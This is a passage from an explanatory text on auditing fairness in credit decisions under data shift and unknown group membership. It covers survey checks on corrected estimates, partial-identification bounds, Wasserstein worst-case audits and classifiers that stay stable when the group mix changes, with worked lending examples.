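To settle such cases, the bank has to learn which group some people in the target set belong to. Suppose it asks 100 randomly chosen accepted applicants, and all of them answer. If 15% are members, the standard error of this estimate is 3.6 points. The ACC estimate has a standard error of 3.8 points, so the two could differ by about 10 points through chance alone. With 100 answers, the bank could detect only a large failure of the assumption.

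The answers also improve the estimate. Vaz and colleagues average the survey result and the corrected estimate, giving more weight to whichever has the smaller expected error. With E for each estimate's mean squared error, the weight on the corrected estimate is:

w = E(survey) / [E(survey) + E(corrected)]

In this case, the standard error of the average is 2.6 points, about 30% lower than that of either estimate. But the formula for the weight assumes the correction is unbiased. If the shift assumption has failed, averaging pulls a sound survey estimate towards a biased one, so the bank should compare the two estimates before averaging them.

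### Bounds when group and decision are in separate data

When only a proxy such as address connects the data on decisions with the data on group membership, many disparities can fit. Kallus, Mao and Zhou work out the full range in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*. Among people with the same address, let s be the share who belong to the group and a the share whom the lender accepts. The share who are both members and accepted must lie between:

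max(0, s + a − 1) and min(s, a)

Adding up these limits over all addresses gives the lowest and highest possible acceptance rates for the group.

In the earlier example of a town with two neighbourhoods, the rich one had 70 advantaged and 30 disadvantaged applicants, and the poor one had the reverse. The lender approved 73 people in the rich neighbourhood and 27 in the poor one. The number of advantaged people approved must be between 43 and 70 in the rich neighbourhood and between 0 and 27 in the poor one. The advantaged group's approval rate is therefore between 43% and 97%, and the gap between the groups could be from −14 to +94 points, whereas the true gap was 10 points.

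The range narrows when the proxy nearly determines either the group or the decision. If the lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one, both limits of the range equal a gap of 40 points.

An extra assumption can also narrow the range. If the auditor assumes that the lender's approval rates for the two groups differ by at most 10 points within each neighbourhood, the range shrinks from [−14, 94] to [10, 27].

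These bounds do not account for a shift between the two data sets. Suppose the lender still approves only the rich neighbourhood, but advantaged people now make up half of the poor one. The true gap is now 21 points, but an auditor using an old census table would still calculate upper and lower bounds of 40 points.

### Worst cases within a chosen distance

Another approach calculates how large the disparity could become if the population changed by a limited amount. *From Fragile to Certified* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2025) measures the change with the Wasserstein distance, which in its simplest form is the smallest average change in people's features that would turn one population into another. The auditor chooses a maximum distance, δ, and calculates the largest disparity in any population within that distance of the original.

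The audit holds the shares of groups and outcomes fixed and lets features change within each group. Prior probability shift is the reverse, so the audit covers feature changes that ACC does not account for, but not changes in the group mix. It also requires data that record everyone's group.

Suppose the bank accepts people with credit scores of at least 600, and no score can change by more than 20 points. If 5% of each group score just above the cut-off and 5% just below, then in the worst case the members just above it fall below and the other people just below it rise above. The disparity could then grow from −0.244 to −0.344. The opposite changes could shrink it to −0.144.

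When δ limits the average change across applicants instead of each person's change, the worst-case change is larger for small groups. If the average may be 1 point per applicant, the entire change could fall on one group. That would be 3.7 points per member for a group that makes up 27% of applicants, but 50 points per member for a 2% group.

Ehyaei and colleagues tested the method on applications for home equity loans. They sampled 1,000 applicants, trained a classifier and calculated its worst-case disparity with δ = 0.01, then repeated this 10,000 times. The worst case usually exceeded the disparity in the full data set. They also prove that, for large enough samples, it does so with high probability. But the samples came from the full data set, so this experiment shows protection against sampling error, not against a real change in the population. An auditor also can't determine from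 the data which δ is large enough for next year's applicants.

### Classifiers that stay stable when the group mix changes

Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, deal with the change that the Wasserstein audit leaves out. They let the group's share, π, vary, while the features and outcomes within each group stay the same. If the classifier accepts 40% of group S = 1 and 80% of group S = 0, its overall acceptance rate is:

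0.8 − 0.4π

The overall acceptance rate falls from 80% to 40% as π rises from 0 to 1. The slope is the demographic disparity, so a classifier has demographic parity exactly when its overall acceptance rate does not depend on the group mix.

Groups can have equal acceptance rates at any overall rate, so Taturyan and colleagues also keep the overall rate close to a chosen target. They train 30 classifiers on data reweighted to different group mixes, then look for the weighted average of the classifiers that makes the fewest errors while staying near the target. Their guarantee covers every group share in a range at once, but is looser towards the ends. If all shares in the range are equally likely during training, the permitted deviation at either end is 2.7 times that in the middle.

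On Adult and COMPAS, the method stayed closer to its target than every competing method in all the tests. This sometimes reduced its accuracy, most clearly on Adult when the goal was demographic parity. The researchers also trained classifiers on California census data and applied them to 11 other states with different racial compositions. Their method again stayed closest to the target in every state, but its acceptance rate still varied somewhat with racial composition. They attribute this variation to other differences between the states.

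A lender could use this method to make its decisions less sensitive to the group mix. It does not help an auditor who has to estimate unknown group shares, and training it requires data on people's groups.

### Wide ranges and narrow estimates

| | What may change | What must stay the same | Where groups must be known |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACC with an interval | Group shares | The group classifier's error rates | Auxiliary set |
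| Bounds for separate data | How decisions relate to group among people with the same proxy value | Group shares at each proxy value | Separate data set |
| Wasserstein audit | Features, up to a chosen distance | Shares of groups and outcomes | Data being audited |
| Stable classifier | Group shares | Features and outcomes within groups | Training data |

None of these ranges is valid under every change. The bounds for separate data are wide because they assume nothing about how a lender treats neighbours from different groups, but they can still be wrong if the census table is old. Taturyan and colleagues argue that specifying the kind of shift avoids guarantees too loose to be useful. However, such a guarantee no longer holds if a different shift occurs, as partly happened between the states.

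As a compromise, a bank can vary the quantity it is least sure of. In the running example, suppose the group classifier's false positive rate could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.15 instead of exactly 0.10, and could differ between accepted and rejected applicants. ACC would then estimate the group's share of accepted applicants at between 8% and 21%, and its share of rejected applicants at between 30% and 39%. The disparity would lie between −0.38 and −0.12. This range excludes sampling error but is about as wide as the 95% interval for it, and a range that included both would be wider. For a group that makes up 2% of applicants, the same variation in the false positive rate would make the estimated share range from below zero to almost 9%, and the bank could not tell whether it favours or disfavours the group.
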